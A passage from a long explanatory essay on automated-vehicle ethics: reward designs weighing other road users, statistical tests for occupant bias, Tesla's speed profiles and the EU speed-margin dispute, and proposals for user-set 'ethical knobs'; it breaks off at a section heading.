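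A driver at 0° is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. A driver at 45° weighs their own and the other person's reward equally, and a driver at 90° cares only about the other person's. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss. If the rewards consisted only of avoided risk, the occupant weight for an angle φ would be cos φ divided by sin φ. An angle of 45° would give a weight of 1, and 31° would give 1.67, the weight at which the car in the braking example starts to swerve.

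Schwarting and colleagues estimated the angles of real drivers from recordings of 92 merges on a US highway. For each candidate angle, they calculated the path a driver with that angle would take, and chose the angle whose path came closest to the real one. Treating every driver as egoistic reduced the error in predicted positions by about 5% compared with a model that ignored the interaction between drivers, and estimating each driver's angle during the merge reduced it by about 25%.

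Merging drivers were also more competitive than the others, so a system that learned to merge from recordings like these could learn to be competitive too. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an automated car might deliberately become more competitive when merging, because other drivers expect it. Their 25% improvement is in predicting where cars will go, and doesn't show that anyone would be safer.

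*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the use of a single scale. An angle describes only the balance between two concerns, so it can fail to distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, from a selfish one, who cares a great deal about their own. Likewise, an automated car that passes cyclists too closely may also be endangering its own occupants, in which case the fault is poor driving rather than favouritism.

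More recent experiments put other people into the training reward. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, studied cars that learn which streets to take. Each car's reward is

r = −e − βm

where e is its own travel time, m is the total time it adds to everyone else's trips, and β is the weight on other people. To calculate m, the researchers rerun the day's traffic without that car and compare the results.

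In a simulation of traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, 40% of the vehicles were automated. When those cars were selfish (β = 0), they lengthened other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%. With the social term, the increase was 1.1%, and the automated cars also got faster trips. Raising β further could help human drivers more, while slowing the automated cars and traffic overall.

These are small delays, not injuries. But the experiment shows one innocent reason why a designer might choose a selfish reward: it takes much less computation. With 400 automated cars and 10,000 simulated days of training, calculating m for every car would take four million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues got similar results by calculating m only for the cars whose choices affected traffic most.

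Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether human examples make a reward-trained car better or worse for other people. Their simulated cars earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Some versions were also penalised for straying too far from a policy trained by imitation. The researchers tested the cars in 10,000 new traffic scenes where all the other road users followed paths recorded in real traffic.

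| Training | Recorded driving used | Collisions the car caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Reward and imitation | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Reward and imitation | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The reward-only cars sometimes drove through narrow gaps where the cars with human examples waited for others to pass. Copying people made the cars in this experiment less pushy, the opposite of what Goodall feared. But the experiment didn't test that fear directly. The examples came from nine-second scenes of mostly ordinary traffic, and only from the vehicle that recorded each scene, so they contained few of the panicked reflexes Goodall had in mind. The collision figures also don't show who would have been hurt.

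Adding other people's risk to the training doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn to reduce it. Li and Okhrin noticed that the ethical cost was close to zero at most moments, so the system had little chance to learn from the dangerous ones, and they changed the training to revisit those more often. When they left that change out of their main planner, the version trained on the ethical cost put others at slightly more risk than the selfish version under the two stricter limits (0.165 against 0.154, and 0.139 against 0.128). The differences are small compared with the variation between scenes, but they are no evidence that the ethical cost was helping.

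### Looking for the bias in real cars

No public evidence shows that any car on the road has learned to favour its occupants over other people. All the experiments comparing selfish and social training took place in simulation. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because people outside the companies have had little chance to look for any.

To use crash trends as Goodall proposed, investigators would first need a set of comparable crashes, such as collisions between an automated car and an ordinary car of similar size. Suppose that without any bias, the people outside the automated car should suffer the worse injury in half of them. Investigators want to know whether the true share is higher. The number of crashes they need is roughly

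n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the share without bias and p₁ is the true share. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.4, and dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780 crashes.

| True share in which outsiders suffer the worse injury | Crashes needed |
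|---|---|
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |

If there is no bias, outsiders should come off worse in about 390 of 780 crashes. The investigators would conclude that the car favoured its occupants if outsiders came off worse in at least 418. If the true share were 55%, the average would be 429 crashes, so the investigators would still miss the bias about one time in five.

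The harder problem is knowing whether the unbiased share is 50%. Cyclists are nearly always hurt more than car occupants in a collision, whatever software is driving, so crashes with cyclists need a different baseline. If investigators assume 50% when the correct figure is 53%, they will eventually find bias in a fair car, and more data will only make them more confident in the mistake. Software updates are also a problem, because 780 crashes spread over ten versions may provide little evidence about any one of them.

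The US seems to have enough data to try. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires makers to report crashes that hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow, if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 such reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert, who writes for the electric-car site Electrek, thinks the number may be high partly because people drive so many miles with Tesla's systems switched on.

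In almost every crash report, Tesla withholds the account of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was approved for that road, calling them confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their accounts. Outsiders need the account to tell which crashes are comparable and the version to tell which software was driving.

Lambert has been working around this by matching the remaining details, such as the time, city and vehicle, to local news reports of fatal crashes. Lambert (2026) reported one match, a Tesla that crossed a median and killed a man, in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. The following month, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

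None of this is evidence that these systems favour their own occupants. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance on and another vehicle hit it from behind. The Tesla's driver died both times. Individual crashes can't establish a trend, and with a Level 2 system the human may have been steering at the end. Europeans would also have difficulty checking, because the Dutch regulator that approved Tesla's supervised system in April 2026 sealed its safety review at the company's request.

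Testers with access to the software wouldn't have to wait for crashes. They could run the braking example many times in a simulator, gradually raising the risk that swerving poses to the cyclist. A car that treats everyone equally should stop swerving once that risk passes 2%, because at 2% braking and swerving carry the same total risk. If it keeps swerving until the risk reaches 3.5%, it is acting as if its occupant weight were 2. A learned policy may not switch so neatly, but the method works even if nobody wrote an occupant weight into the network.

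### Putting rules around the learning

Goodall proposed a remedy in three phases, each to begin when the technology was ready:

1. **Rules first.** Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on public rules, for example that an injury is better than a death and that the most vulnerable road users come first. If the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should "brake and evade".
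2. **Learning within the rules.** A neural network trains on simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions as more or less ethical, with as much time as they need. The rules stay in force as limits on what the network can do.
3. **Explanations in plain language.** Software translates the network's reasoning into words, so that investigators can understand a bad decision and correct it.

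Public rules and unhurried scoring by people deal with several of the sources of bias. Makers will find it harder to add extra self-protection to a car if its rules are public. People who score actions at leisure teach the network their considered views rather than their reflexes, and they needn't be the car's customers.

But the rules leave many choices open. "An injury is better than a death" doesn't settle whose injury to risk, and most choices on the road are between small risks of similar harm. In the braking example, the fallback instruction to brake and evade doesn't settle whether the occupants or the cyclist should bear more of the risk. Putting vulnerable users first would settle it, if the car applied that rule to a 3% risk as well as to a certain collision.

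The explanations could also mislead. An explanation such as "The car moved left to keep clear of the truck" may be true and still leave out the cyclist on the left. Goodall accepts that some of a network's decisions won't fit any simple rule.

Ten years later, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, described cars that rely mainly on deep learning and have no explicit ethical goals. They proposed a hybrid in which learned parts handle tasks such as recognising objects, while people write the car's goals in a form that others can read and change. The goals would follow "augmented utilitarianism", which aims to minimise harm but also considers moral rules, character and the viewpoint of the people affected. The public would help decide, over several rounds, what counts as harm.

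Gros and colleagues point out that even a purely learned system has a goal function. The imitation loss and the reward formulas above are examples, and their omissions are easy to see once the formulas are written down. The case against learned driving is less convincing where it relies on GAIA-1, a model that the British company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. GAIA-1 generates video of driving scenes, so it shows little about how Wayve's cars weigh one person's risk against another's.

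*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) combines rules and learning inside the reward itself:

R = 0.3 × (basic safety) + 0.7 × (learned human preferences) + λ × (explicit ethical rules)

The preferences come from people who judge the car's actions. The explicit rules include a penalty of 100 for deliberately driving through a pedestrian to reduce injuries elsewhere, which is meant to outweigh any possible gain. But λ multiplies the explicit rules, so a small enough λ makes the penalty small too. And a penalty during training only discourages an action, as the policy that drove around the red light shows. A separate layer of rules that rejects forbidden paths while the car is driving would set a firmer limit.

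Even then, the rules depend on the output of the learned parts. Suppose a hybrid car gives everyone equal weight, in a file that any inspector can read, but its learned prediction system estimates the risk to cyclists at half its true level. In the braking example, the car would score braking at 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 and swerving at 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so it would swerve, exactly as if its occupant weight were 2. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare the car's predictions with what actually happens, separately for occupants, cyclists and pedestrians.

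## What users can still adjust

Users can't change the weight the software gives to occupants or the data it was trained on. In some cars they can still influence how fast the software drives. This choice affects other people, because a faster car saves its occupants time but hits a pedestrian harder. Tesla has changed this control several times since 2021, and drivers, regulators and the company disagree about who should have it.

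### From rolling stops to Mad Max

In October 2021, Tesla let drivers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta choose a Chill, Average or Assertive profile. It told them that an Assertive car would follow more closely, change lanes more often and sometimes creep past a stop sign without halting. Many people make these rolling stops, although US traffic law forbids them.

Tesla's software let a car roll through an all-way stop only if it was moving no faster than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less, with a clear view and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. NHTSA still considered this a safety risk. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled rolling stops with a software update, even though drivers had a duty to supervise the car and Tesla knew of no crashes the function had caused.

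Tesla also let drivers set a speed offset, the amount by which the car could exceed the posted limit. During another recall in 2023, according to NHTSA's file, Tesla removed the fixed offset and kept only the percentage. The two differ most on slow streets. In a 30 km/h zone, a fixed offset of 15 km/h lets a car drive at 45 km/h, while a 15% offset lets it drive at 34.5 km/h.

Tesla removed the margin in Version 14, released in October 2025. According to the release notes, which the tracking service Tessie reproduces in *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel now changes the speed profile instead of setting a precise offset in miles or kilometres per hour, and a more assertive profile means a higher maximum speed. Until Version 14, then, drivers could evidently still set a number while driving, whatever happened to the menu option in 2023.

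The US owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five profiles:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative than Chill, according to the release notes |
| Chill | Not described | Slower lanes, very few lane changes |
| Standard | "Normal speed", adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent changes |
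| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent changes |

Sloth is the only setting with any promise about the speed limit. That same October, an owner complained to NHTSA that Standard often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively, and that the previous version had let drivers cap the car's speed at 10% or 15% over the limit (*NHTSA ODI #11695916*, 2025, reproduced by vindecoder.site).

Drivers also posted videos of Mad Max going well above the limit. NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information about the mode, and that the human driver is fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. It had been stricter about rolling stops, which are also illegal and which the car also performed under a driver's supervision. One practical difference is that Tesla could switch off rolling stops because they were a separate function with written conditions. A habit of driving at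 78 in a 50 zone is harder to remove cleanly if it comes from a trained network.

### What else determines the speed

The profile is only one influence on the car's speed. Tesla's manual also lists navigation data, posted limits, the speed of other vehicles on the road and "historical data from other Tesla vehicles", but gives no formula for combining them. If a driver picks Standard, what counts as normal speed on a particular street depends partly on how other people have driven there.

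Tesla doesn't explain in the manual whether people or software were driving those other cars. If both count, the software's speed on a street this month becomes part of the evidence for what is normal there next month. If the software drives too fast there, its speed could then look like what human drivers prefer.

Software updates can change how a driving profile behaves even if the driver changes no settings. Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy* reports that some owners found the Standard profile too fast, while others saw Mad Max drive below the speed limit. In January 2026, one car in Mad Max was doing 32 mph in a 35 mph zone after the traffic ahead had pulled away. The article's writer, who uses the system for more than 72% of miles driven, constantly switches profiles to keep the speed reasonable.

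The manuals also differ from each other. In the Model 3 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* on the company's Chinese website, Sloth drives "at or below" the limit instead of under it. According to the US manual, written for the Model S, a driver can cancel a lane change by cancelling the turn signal, but according to the Model 3 edition this may not work and the driver should use the steering wheel. The differences may simply reflect newer software. In both editions Sloth is the default, but the car remembers the last profile chosen, so a driver who selects Hurry for one trip will get it again on the next.

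Besides choosing the profile, drivers can decide whether the car uses carpool lanes, where it parks on arrival and, with the turn signal, when it changes lanes, according to the US manual. The manual lists no setting for the gap the car leaves when it passes a cyclist, so a driver who wants a wider gap has to take over.

Drivers can always take over, but doing so is harder when the car doesn't require hands on the wheel. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, points out that the driver must first move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning, while watching the traffic. Because the software sometimes reacts faster than a person, the driver also has to anticipate its mistakes. In its manual, Tesla reminds drivers that "You are driving Model S at all times" and warns them never to predict where the car will stop or continue through an intersection.

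### A ticket in Quebec

In July 2026 a police officer in Quebec stopped Lambert, the Electrek journalist who has been matching Tesla's crash reports to news stories. Lambert had switched on Full Self-Driving less than two minutes earlier to show it to two friends. According to Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket*, the car was in Standard and had reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Lambert accepted responsibility and agreed to pay the ticket.

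Lambert complains that Tesla removed the setting that would have prevented the speeding. Before version 14, Lambert used to set the margin over the limit at 15 km/h, which would have held the car to about 65 km/h on that road. None of the five profiles replaces that setting. Sloth and Chill are too slow for Lambert, and Hurry is too fast. Standard is sometimes too slow, but on this road it went 28 km/h over the limit. Lambert argues that a company that holds drivers accountable for their speed should let them set it.

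This is one driver's account of one trip. The dashcam video shows that the system was on and that Lambert wasn't pressing the accelerator, but it doesn't show the profile, and Lambert doesn't give the speed of the surrounding traffic. The argument doesn't depend much on those details, though, because Tesla's manual holds the driver responsible for the speed and gives no way to set a maximum.

The old margin would probably have spared Lambert the ticket, since Quebec police generally tolerate 10 to 20 km/h over. It would have done less for a pedestrian. The distance a car needs to stop is roughly

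d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and firm braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road with a limit of 50 km/h. The last column gives each car's remaining speed at the point where a car that had kept to the limit would have stopped. The 10% and 50% margins are the ones European regulators argued about in 2026.

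| Maximum speed allowed | Speed | Distance to stop | Speed left after 28 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | 50 km/h | 28 m | 0 |
| 10% margin | 55 km/h | 32 m | 28 km/h |
| Lambert's old margin of 15 km/h | 65 km/h | 41 m | 50 km/h |
| 50% margin | 75 km/h | 52 m | 66 km/h |
| Standard on Lambert's road | 78 km/h | 55 m | 71 km/h |

If a child stepped out 28 metres ahead, a car at Lambert's preferred speed would hit the child at 50 km/h. Software can react in less than a second, which would shorten all the stopping distances, but the faster cars would still need much more road. Lambert's margin lets the driver control the risk of a fine and, to some extent, the risk to other people, who have no say in the margin.

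### Learning what drivers want without asking

In an August 2026 post quoted by Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, responded that maximum-speed control was "an anti pattern", programmers' slang for a popular solution that causes more trouble than it solves. Elluswamy wrote that Tesla was instead working on better learning of users' "implied preferences". One owner in Australia replied that incorrect speed zones were the main reason for switching the system off, and another wrote that Tesla should start accepting liability for speeding tickets.

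Elluswamy's view has some merit. A single margin doesn't suit every road, because a driver may want to go 10 km/h over the limit on an empty bypass but not exceed it at all outside a school. If the car misreads a sign, a limit based on that sign will also be wrong. A system that really knew what the driver wanted on each road would be better than a fixed margin.

The post gives no method, but drivers' interventions are the obvious evidence. Pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile suggests the car was going too slowly for the driver, and braking or choosing a slower profile suggests it was going too fast. With enough records, engineers can train a model to estimate how likely a particular driver is to intervene at each speed on each kind of road, and the car can pick a speed at which intervention is unlikely.

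A reaction is weak evidence of what someone thinks is right. A driver may brake out of fright and decide a moment later that the car was driving well, or accelerate because the driver behind is hooting. If a driver brakes at 78 km/h, the car records the same pedal press whether the driver objects to the speed or has seen a dog or a police car.

Silence is worse evidence. Suppose half of all drivers are cautious and would like at most 60 in a 50 zone, while the other half are happy at 75. When the car does 75, cautious drivers intervene on 30% of trips. The rest of the time they don't notice the speed, can't be bothered, or have guests in the car. Happy drivers intervene on 5% of trips for unrelated reasons. After one trip without an intervention, the probability that the driver is cautious is

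(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

One quiet trip barely moves the estimate from 50%, while an intervention would have raised it to 86%. After ten quiet trips the estimate falls below 5%, and the system could reasonably conclude that this driver likes going fast.

But that calculation assumes that a cautious driver has an independent 30% chance of intervening on each trip. Suppose instead that 30% of cautious drivers intervene every time and the other 70% never do, perhaps because they don't know that the scroll wheel changes the profile. The average is still 30%, but after ten quiet trips the probability that the driver is cautious is 54%, higher than at the start. Both assumptions give the same intervention rate across the fleet, so a maker would have to follow individual drivers over time, or ask them, to tell which conclusion was right.

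Lambert's trip shows how this could go wrong. The car accelerated for nearly two minutes, and Lambert let it. By the time the officer appeared, a system that treated silence as approval would have learned that Lambert accepts driving 78 in a 50 zone.

A driver's habits on one road can also be a poor guide to what they want on another. Lambert is happy with the Standard profile on the highway, where it cruises at 111 km/h, 11% over Quebec's usual limit of 100. Lambert does not approve when the same profile drives at 78 in a 50 zone, which is 56% over. More highway driving would teach the system very little about side streets.

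Even a perfect record of how someone drives wouldn't show how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. People drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated automated cars with different styles, including their own, without being told which was theirs. They tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs, although they drove more aggressively than that. Preferences also varied with the situation.

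Age may also matter. In another simulator study, *Driving Comfort, Enjoyment and Acceptance of Automated Driving* (Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, 2018), younger drivers preferred a style like their own, while older drivers preferred unfamiliar styles that were faster than their own. Both studies were small, and nobody in a simulator can get hurt or fined, but they give makers good reason not to assume that a driver who speeds wants a car that speeds. Many people seem to think they drive more carefully than they do, and that self-image is arguably closer to their values than their driving is.

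Interventions also leave out everyone outside the car. According to Teslarati, Tesla aims to minimise disengagements. A car can achieve that by doing what its driver wants or by doing things its driver doesn't notice.

### Sweden's objection

Lambert wants drivers to decide how far over the speed limit the car may go, but Sweden's transport administration thinks nobody should be able to set that.

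The dispute began after the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's system in April 2026. Other EU countries could recognise the approval or wait for an EU-wide vote. European drivers don't have the five profiles. A Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026) describes two functions that Tesla offers them instead. Speed Offset lets the driver set a speed margin of up to 50%, and Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to surrounding traffic. Tesla's AI chief called Speed Offset an anti-pattern, but it was still available in Europe.

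Traficom explains that the margin sets a maximum speed, and the car doesn't constantly drive at it as it would with cruise control. The percentage applies to the limit the car has detected. If the car detects a limit of 50 in a 30 zone, a 50% margin lets it drive at 75, two and a half times the true limit. With a 10% margin, the same mistake allows 55.

Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the margin. The car sometimes detects a speed limit that is too low and would otherwise drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. The first reason better supports letting the driver press the accelerator than giving the car standing permission to speed. The second is a real problem, which Lambert also describes with the example of a robot doing exactly 50 while everyone else does 60. Waymo made its robotaxis more assertive for a similar reason.

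Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's safety case for European regulators, offers some evidence on Contextual Max Speed. Tesla's staff took 708 random samples of European driving in which the car had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases it was no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic, and in 99.9% no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. This is good evidence that the car keeps to the speed of surrounding traffic, but it doesn't establish that this speed was safe. A car doing 64 in a 50 zone would still be below the median if most others were doing 65.

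*Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Belgian safety group tested the system in Brussels and found the car speeding in 55% of the 30 km/h zones it tried, at an average of 44 km/h. A 50% margin allows 45 km/h in such a zone, so the average is consistent with a car using nearly all of the margin, though a misread sign could produce the same speed.

In a letter dated 30 April, the Swedish administration argued that allowing automated systems to exceed speed limits systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation". It recommended a vote against approval unless the function was removed. In September the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, also objected, asking the EU in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) to reject two of the system's speed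 functions.

Officials in Denmark and Estonia answered that the driver is responsible. RDW had said the same about the whole system when approving it. This determines who is fined for speeding, but a faster car still needs more distance to stop. Traficom, which viewed the system positively overall, accepted that drivers can speed in any car and with ordinary cruise control. But it noted that speeding is very common in Finland and would probably be common with this system too, and that software based on deep learning may struggle at speeds it wasn't trained for.

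The drawback of Sweden's position is that a car that never exceeds the limit will annoy the drivers behind it. Martins (2026), in *Tesla reduz velocidade do FSD/TAD na Europa*, suggests driving at 30 or 40 km/h on Portuguese streets with those limits and counting how many drivers honk. Martins still thinks the authorities should change the sign if a limit is wrong. That seems right for software in particular, because a margin above the limit built into the car would apply to good limits, such as those outside schools, as well as bad ones. A town can correct a bad limit publicly and for everyone at once.

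### From 50% to 10%

In November 2026 RDW announced that it had assessed and approved changes to the system, along with a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, that the maximum speed margin had fallen from 50% to 10%. In a 100 km/h zone, a car can now drive at up to 110 km/h, down from 150. San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, adds that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

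The defaults also changed. According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Dutch notice, the margin returns to 0% every time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off until the driver turns them on. European drivers who want to speed must therefore choose to do so on each trip, while American drivers who pick Mad Max keep it until they change the setting. This makes the European setting better evidence of what the driver wants, since it can't be left over from an earlier trip.

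Afonso writes that Tesla requested the changes, while Martins writes that RDW demanded them. Both could be true, since a maker has to apply for a change even when a regulator has insisted on it. Germany also had a part in the changes, having promised to support EU-wide approval if Tesla changed the name and capped the margin at 10%.

Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ten states had accepted the system individually by early November. Germany and Italy, two of the three most populous states, had declared their support. Sweden still wanted no margin, and France and Belgium had concerns about speeding, especially in towns. As of early December the EU had not voted. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date. The Danish road authority expects that if the states reject the system,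 the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will lapse too.

A 10% margin satisfies neither Lambert nor Sweden. On a 50 km/h road, a driver can now ask for at most 5 km/h over the limit, so offering Lambert's 15 would be illegal, and Sweden would still have cars on its roads that exceed the limit by design. But both would get a maximum that the driver knows in advance and that an update can't quietly change, which the US profiles lack. The margin is also a modest moral setting, because it fixes how much extra risk a driver may impose on others to save time. Philosophers have proposed much more ambitious ones.

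### In the back of a robotaxi

Robotaxi passengers have even less control. Someone riding with Waymo can change the destination, ask the car to pull over, call a support agent, and adjust the temperature and music. They can't set a speed margin, choose a driving profile or use the steering wheel.

When Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025, the change affected every passenger in the cities where it was introduced, including those who had liked the more cautious driving. A Tesla driver who preferred caution could have switched from the Standard setting to Chill. Waymo passengers can rate a trip afterwards, which gives the company more feedback to learn from, but a low rating doesn't show whether the car was too timid or too pushy unless the passenger explains. A passenger who would rather wait behind a cyclist than pass can ask the car to pull over, but the car has usually passed the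 cyclist by then.

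## Whether users should choose the ethical settings

An ethics setting would let users decide much more than Europe's 10% speed margin does. With it, they could set the occupant weight, or a similar number that determines whose safety the car puts first. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such settings since at least 2014.

### The case for asking the user

The philosopher Jason Millar starts with Jane, an invented heart patient based on real patients' accounts. A defibrillator in her chest shocks her heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. During a meeting at work, it saves her life with seven series of shocks, which feel like being kicked by a horse. If Jane later decides she doesn't want to be revived, the device will still shock her unless someone deactivates it, and she can't do that herself.

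Millar calls the defibrillator a moral proxy because it stands in for a person in a moral decision, like a relative who makes medical choices for an unconscious patient. A good proxy carries out the patient's wishes, not their own. A defibrillator that Jane can't switch off may carry out someone else's wishes instead of hers.

Millar applies the same idea to the tunnel case, in which the car must hit a child or kill its occupant. If engineers program the car always to protect the occupant, it acts on the company's behalf. The occupant, whom Millar calls Steve, may believe in risking his own life for a child. Millar considers programming the car this way paternalistic even if Steve would have made the same choice, because nobody asked him. Steve could decide only if he were asked beforehand because, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out, there may be no time to press an override button.

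Millar (2014), in *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*, compares makers choosing ethical settings for users to medicine before informed consent, when doctors commonly made important decisions for patients and often deceived them. Today, a doctor who doesn't get a patient's informed consent is liable. Millar suggests that a maker's failure to get users' consent on deep moral questions could count as a kind of product defect.

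One weakness of the comparison is that Jane's choice mainly affects Jane, while Steve's setting also determines what happens to the child. Millar gives Steve the decision because Steve's life is at risk and the manufacturer's isn't, but the child's life is at risk too. The argument therefore gives better grounds for denying the manufacturer authority over the setting than for giving it to the user.

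Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, find that automation can both reduce and increase users' autonomy. People who want to make their own driving decisions are better off with partial automation, which leaves some decisions to them. But a car that does all the driving gives people more freedom to live as they like, especially those who can't drive because of age or disability and would be poorly suited to sharing control with the software.

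An ethics setting would let users make the moral choice in advance and then read a book during the ride, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that such indirect control is enough. One reason comes from Fossa's work on automated route planning. A passenger may want the car to avoid a neighbourhood that feels unsafe, but not on the way to hospital in an emergency. A driver would simply change route, while a passenger would have to think of the exception when choosing the settings. Similarly, someone who normally wants the car to wait behind cyclists may not want it to wait when a woman is in labour on the back seat.

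### A knob from altruist to egoist

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out what the control might look like. Their first version has three positions:

- **Altruist:** the car sacrifices its passengers to save people outside.
- **Impartial:** everyone counts equally, so the car minimises deaths. A default or a random choice settles ties.
- **Egoist:** the car sacrifices people outside to save its passengers.

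If the passengers are in no danger, the knob makes no difference and the car minimises deaths.

The three lawyers had a legal reason for proposing the knob, which gives the choice to a person whose own life is at stake. Many legal systems excuse drivers who save their own lives at someone else's expense, under a defence called necessity. A programmer safe in an office may not be able to use that defence, and Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would accept programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

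The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, so the second version is a continuous dial. Its position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight given to an outsider's. The planner scores each option by multiplying the weight of the person at risk by their probability of death, then chooses the option with the lower score. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing someone outside. At x = 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the outsider's risk were 70%, staying would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car (x = 0.5) would still swerve.

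In planner terms, the occupant weight is x ÷ (1 − x). The last column applies this weight to the earlier choice between braking, which is riskier for the occupants, and swerving, which is riskier for the cyclist.

| Knob position | Occupant weight | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | Brakes |
| 0.5 | 1 | Brakes |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | Brakes |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 19 | Swerves |
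| 0.99 | 99 | Swerves |

The behaviour changes at 0.625, slightly right of the middle, and a passenger who turned the knob past that point would feel no difference. The dial is much more sensitive at the far end than in the middle. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the weight by half, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by five. Contissa and colleagues describe a car set to 0.99 that stays on course, where it is certain to kill someone, rather than swerve and take a 2% risk of killing its passenger. They doubt that the necessity defence should cover this, and expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

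The middle position also leaves some choices open. Suppose one pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying if the car stays on course, and three passers-by each have a 60% chance of dying if it swerves. A planner that minimises expected deaths stays on course, because 0.9 is less than 1.8. One that protects whoever faces the highest risk swerves. Both are impartial, and the knob doesn't let users choose between them. Contissa and colleagues favour staying on course here, because someone who didn't know which of the four they would be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 45% chance if it swerves.

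A knob is harder to add to a learned policy, because the policy may contain no number for the knob to adjust. A maker could train the policy with many different weights and feed it the knob's position as an input. Testers would then have to check that the car becomes more considerate as the user turns the knob to the left.

### Lin's objection

The philosopher Patrick Lin objected to this idea before anyone had proposed the knob. In *Here's a terrible idea*, Lin (2014) imagines one customer who wants a car that puts its owner's life above all others, another who wants everyone's life to count equally, and a third who wants to minimise legal liability and costs. Lin worries that once a company sells a choice of whom to endanger, someone may ask for something worse, such as a car set to hit poor people rather than rich ones, or to hit people of a particular race.

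One reply is to offer users fewer choices. The knob only sets how the car weighs people inside it against people outside, so a racist passenger could set it to egoist but couldn't choose which people outside the car to hit. A maker can also leave personal traits out of the planner, as the Munich researchers did with age and gender. Santoni de Sio and Fossa add that a car programmed to hit women or people of colour would already be illegal in many jurisdictions.

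This answers the crudest version of the objection. But Santoni de Sio and Fossa also warn that drivers' combined preferences could systematically disadvantage some groups, such as cyclists or elderly people. If most users turn their knobs to the right, the extra risk falls on pedestrians and cyclists, including many children and people who can't afford a car, even if nobody intends it.

Lin also objects that a maker could avoid blame by pointing to the customer's choice of setting, which might leave the user solely responsible for the result. Contissa and colleagues partly accept this, since their knob is meant to give users responsibility, but they agree with Lin that a maker should also be liable if its knob allows an illegal setting. That would give makers a reason to limit the settings they offer. Lin wants the industry to write ethical standards itself, and regulators to step in if it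 can't or won't.

### Why everyone might choose selfishly

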